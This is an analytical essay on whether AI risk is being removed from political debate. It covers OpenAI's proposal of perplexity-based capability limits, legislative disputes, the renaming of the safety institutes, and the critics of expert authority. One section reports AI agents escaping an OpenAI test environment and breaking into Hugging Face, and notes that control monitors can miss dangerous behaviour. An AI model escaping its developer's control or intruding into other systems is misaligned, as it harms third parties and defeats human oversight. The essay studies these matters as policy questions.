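A recent proposal shows how a political question can come to centre on a measurement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles behind the proposal: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed about a week earlier.

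Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average over a long text is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but wrote that he did not know what they would be.

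Whether this is a good measure is a technical question, and specialists quickly found problems with it. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 125 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. The second model looks better only because it uses more tokens. Developers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead.

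A more serious problem is that perplexity describes a model only after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as solving problems and writing code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much models gain from such later improvements, using models whose trained parameters are public. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast as among the best open models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

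Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thought loss a good candidate for one measure among several. One commenter he quotes prefers it to a limit on computing power because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

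None of this settles where the limit should be, who should set it or who should enforce it. A perfect measure would leave those questions open as well. The documents differ in how they handle them:

- Pachocki addressed other developers. He wanted them to agree on "an industry standard" that would set a first limit and state what they must achieve before going beyond it, and he hoped to build "a shared scientific basis" for later decisions about pace.
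- Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not.
- Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which companies adopt limits and commit themselves not to cross them. Three of the reply's four parts are about loss as a measure. Anthropic's case for legislation is in Amodei's essay, which came out four days earlier.

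The companies' political documents leave the decision to society, so scientists at the two companies are not simply settling the matter between them, as reading only Pachocki and Kaplan might suggest. But leaving a decision to society has little effect until some institution has the power to make it.

In the proposal, OpenAI also treats the question of whether to keep building smarter AI as closed. It calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the public is invited to discuss only how far and how fast. This is the clearest sign of technification in the example. The other signs are weaker, because OpenAI does not say that ordinary people know too little to take part, and it discusses competition, national interests and individual freedom openly, so it hardly disclaims politics.

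Some of the remaining political choices look technical. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Engineers can estimate how often a monitor would miss dangerous behaviour, but they cannot say on technical grounds alone whether missing one case in a thousand is good enough. That depends on how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it and what they would gain in return.

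Supporters of measurement can fairly argue that it aids political decisions rather than pushing politics aside. A parliament needs a unit of speed to set a speed limit, but the people who make speedometers do not choose the limit. A public decision about AI similarly needs a measure. Publishing the figures also widened the debate. Kaplan observes that companies rarely share such data, and people outside both companies were disputing the measure within days.

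The comparison with speed limits holds only if outsiders can check the measurement. Police can measure a car's speed themselves, but only the company that trained an unreleased model knows its perplexity, unless it gives others access. Choosing perplexity as the unit also favours some concerns over others. A limit on it might help people who fear losing control of AI, but it would do little for those who mainly worry about jobs or the power of a few companies.

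Whether the proposal stays within ordinary politics may also depend on who does the checking. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that governments can require developers to report their training and test results without treating AI as an emergency, just as they already require reports from makers of medicines and aircraft. They think AI would probably have to be securitized before a public authority could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability.

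## Whether AI risk has left political debate

Evidence from 2026 mostly counts against the fourth mark of technification, a decline in open dispute. Legislators in Britain and the United States have argued openly about the goals of AI policy, its costs and who should decide.

### Campaigns, state laws and a leaked bill

More than 125 British lawmakers back a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads it through the campaign group ControlAI. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that Berger also wants heavy investment in British AI, because the country relies completely on American and Chinese models. The lawmakers are bringing AI into politics with these openly political aims. But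 they are also asking the government to treat AI as a security matter, a step Wæver was wary of, and that status could later take AI out of political debate.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the US Congress is arguing about whether to override them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block state rules on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would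 do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

The sharpest dispute came in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court. Outside evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence, and the companies whose models they checked could pay them.

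Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Bullock warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

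This quarrel was mainly about how strictly to regulate evaluators and how much the government should have to prove before it could block a model, and little of it was technical.

However, most of the critics worked on AI policy themselves, and they could object only because somebody had leaked the draft. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said policymakers had wanted to see what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, so it had shared one with "a small number of congressional offices". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate. Companies in many industries offer legislators draft text, but here a company's specialists had written rules for their own work before the public knew about the proposal.

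It is harder to tell how much the public has joined the debate. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that both Republicans and Democrats kept AI near the top of the agenda that autumn, although a safety law before the November election looked unlikely. The parties do seem to disagree over who should regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia resisted a federal attempt to override state AI laws, and that only two of them were Republicans. A single protest is weak evidence, and polls repeated over several years, or counts of hearings and votes, would better show how partisan the issue has become and how closely people follow it.

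### How governments redefined AI safety

Politicians have also changed what counts as AI safety. In 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, to build international agreement on extreme risks. France hosted the February 2025 meeting in Paris, called it the AI Action Summit and emphasised investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a member of the AI safety community who attended, describes the result in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Organisations had to present new security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the first International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and both the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

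In response, Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed addressing extreme risks through a separate, narrower process run closely with technical and security experts, partly because Vance's government might find this less threatening than broad regulation. If so, experts can turn to technification after losing a political argument, as well as to avoid one.

Days after the summit, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its staff would not rule on free speech, discrimination or bias. "They are not politicians – nor should they be," he said. "They are scientists". The staff would continue to study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control.

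The speech is an unusually clear case of technification, and the speaker was a politician. Choosing which harms a public body should study is a political decision. Kyle made that decision and then presented the institute's remaining work as science unrelated to politics, much as Hansen and Nissenbaum had seen politicians do in cyber security. He also said the government could not publicly discuss the results of some of the institute's tests, though it would share them with allies, so outsiders would find that part of its work hard to dispute.

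Observers disagree about how much the new name changed. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, accuses Britain and the United States of erasing the vocabulary and expertise of AI safety. The American government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and told partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Rachovitsa concludes that both institutes now deal only with security, meaning the protection of AI systems from outside attackers. Kyle's list was wider, since it included loss of human control. A security executive quoted in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* doubted the changes would matter much, because earlier efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway". The clearest loss is the study of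 bias and discrimination, which Kyle explicitly ruled out.

American policy has since shifted again. Bullock traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Members of the Trump administration who had dismissed warnings about AI and national security for months began to take them seriously. Experts had already been giving these warnings, which suggests that their authority depends heavily on whether governments have a reason to listen.

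### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought that experts owe part of their authority to the lack of any real disaster. If so, an actual incident might make people less dependent on experts.

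OpenAI's announcement gave politicians something specific to respond to. Within days, lawmakers had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed mandatory security audits, as Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) reports.

The public still needed specialists to explain what had happened. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, so evidence of the agents' actions existed outside the company. The agents' reasons were harder to establish, because OpenAI held most of the records. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend a total of six days on its premises. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research, on contract to METR. Wijk, Cotra and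 Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they point out, but readers have to take their word for it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the investigation incomplete and limited in scope.

METR itself wants outsiders to have more access than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it proposes that independent researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff after a serious incident. METR has carried out pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it works with government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union. These connections probably made its investigation possible, but they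 also give outsiders a fair reason to ask how independent it can be of companies whose cooperation it needs.

The same few people also supply both facts and warnings. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had been observed to do. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". Nobody thinks it improper for doctors to both diagnose and warn, but a patient can usually get a second opinion, whereas very few people had seen the records of this incident.

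The senator in charge of that subcommittee, Josh Hawley, opened an investigation, sent OpenAI 16 questions and complained that the company had left "many important details" out of its published account. He also called it reckless that the company had not taken more drastic action once researchers knew their agents were out of control. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out that the evidence for this charge came from OpenAI. Hawley depended on the company and on specialists for the facts, but he could judge its managers without them. An incident raises questions that legislators are used to asking, about who knew what and who should have acted.

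Hawley also used the experts' authority to widen the dispute. His letter cited three Anthropic researchers who had just estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

### Whether insiders still define the problem

Some critics accept that the debate is loud but argue that industry insiders still decide what it is about. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, compare fear of AI to a moral panic, which is public alarm out of proportion to the harm. Officials and newspapers classically start such panics by turning people against a marginal group, but they argue that the heads of the leading AI companies and their main investors spread alarm about their own products, which makes the products seem powerful and valuable. While people argue about whether a future system might escape human control, they pay less attention to energy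 use, working conditions and who owns the data. Because the threat supposedly has no precedent and needs special expertise, insiders gain authority at the expense of democratic debate, and decisions about energy and labour come to look like engineering decisions.

Luccioni and LaCroix apply this to Hugging Face. In their view, talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable behaviour by a machine, when ordinary rules on cybersecurity and corporate responsibility could have covered them. Hawley's letter partly supports their view, since he too wrote of models "going rogue", but he asked the company about its own conduct.

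Some of their other evidence is hard to reconcile with the argument. They report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026 midterm elections, that most Americans in recent polls opposed building more, and that several places, from San Francisco to Thailand, had temporarily stopped construction. These disputes are about energy and infrastructure, which they argue alarm has taken out of politics. The protests might have been even larger without the talk of extinction, but that claim would need separate evidence.

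Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, frame the complaint in terms of jurisdiction, the right to decide what counts as safety and who is responsible for it. Drawing on studies of disasters such as Chernobyl and the space shuttle *Challenger*, they object that researchers and journalists ask an unrepresentative technical elite about the social effects of its own inventions. Technical tests are attractive partly because their scores are easy to compare, but they protect nobody if managers can release models that fail them.

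Kroll and colleagues take one of their examples from the engineers who keep large websites running. These engineers agree with managers in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept before they delay new features. The standard textbook says this "removes the politics" from negotiations between engineers and product teams. Kroll and colleagues reply that it moves the politics into the setting of the budget and the managers' power to override it. The same could be said of the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks.

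Kroll and colleagues would still rely on experts. They want to give more authority to specialists in how organisations and technology fail together, which would partly replace one expert group with another. They also argue that consulting affected people achieves little unless those people gain some power.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which found a fairly small group with close networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and outsized influence on policy.

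The critics could fit their reply to almost any evidence. They could say that insiders have closed the debate if few people discuss AI risk, or that people are debating on the insiders' terms if many do. To make the reply testable, they would have to say in advance what evidence would count against it.

The claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from other problems is the easiest to test. If it is right, hearings and news coverage about jobs, energy and surveillance should decline as coverage of catastrophic risk grows, after accounting for other events. If they all grow together, the claim is probably wrong.

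Legislation offers another test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding proposals failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. This is the best evidence for the critics so far, but effective lobbying would produce the same result, as would legislators' preference for rules that cost little to follow. Researchers could compare drafts of the bills with company documents and interview the bills' drafters to find out whether lawmakers ever seriously considered a different definition of the problem. A law based on a definition that both the leading companies and safety experts had opposed would be evidence against the critics.

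The experts' authority can also be tested directly. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) distinguishes epistemic authority, which has to be earned, from institutional advantage, where an organisation's standing or control of the evidence substitutes for good grounds for belief. If independent investigators, including some from outside the AI safety community, had full access to a company's records and usually reached the same conclusions as its experts, the experts would have earned much of their authority on factual questions. Frequent disagreement, or the company's refusal to grant such access, would strengthen the critics' case. Even agreement would not give the experts a right to decide how much risk other people should accept.

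### National security or the security of humanity

People who agree that AI is a grave danger still disagree about whom they should claim to protect. Gideon Futerman, who writes about existential risk, argued that the national framing in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay makes disaster more likely. He relied on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had studied ten attempts to treat an issue, such as nuclear weapons, the ozone hole or climate change, as a threat to all humanity. Sears found that these attempts tended to fail when the great powers came to see the issue as a matter of national security.

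This is because each framing suggests a different remedy. A government that fears for its nation will try to stay ahead of its rivals and keep its work secret, while one that fears for humanity has reason to accept limits if others do the same. Futerman points to the physicists who wanted international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and were pushed aside once governments treated it as a national matter. AI safety experts already hold influential posts in government and research, and he argues that they should use them to promote the humanity-wide framing.

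Sears's evidence suggests that the framing caused the failures but does not prove it. Governments that already distrust each other are likely both to talk about national security and to refuse to cooperate. Sears also counts an attempt as a failure only if states did too little to reduce the danger, so a bad outcome is part of his definition of failure.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) question the humanity-wide framing, responding to an earlier essay in which Sears proposed "existential security" as a guide for policy. They argue that speaking of a single humanity hides large differences in who creates extreme risks and who is exposed to them. Past governments have also justified violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. And because a risk, unlike a direct threat, may be distant and uncertain, there is no obvious point at which protective measures should stop.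 Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they say leads to surveillance of the whole planet. They fear that a powerful group could pursue its own interests while "posing as humanity", and that the work of protection would fall to "a global security elite".

The make-up of one large expert panel gives this worry some support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 specialists, who were a narrow sample of the people whose survival is said to be at stake. Among those whose region is listed, 79% were from North America or Europe and two were from Africa. The panel was not a group of industry insiders, however, since only 4% of those with a listed employer worked for a frontier AI company.

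Futerman mainly fears rivalry between states, whereas Hobson and Corry fear what powerful states and experts might do in everyone's name. An agreement to limit AI could partly address both concerns if poorer countries had a real say in what risks to accept, though leading AI countries would have to give up some control. Berger's campaign in Britain combines the two framings by asking for both global regulation and more national AI capability. If Sears is right, these aims will conflict, because other governments may respond to British investment by speeding up their own.
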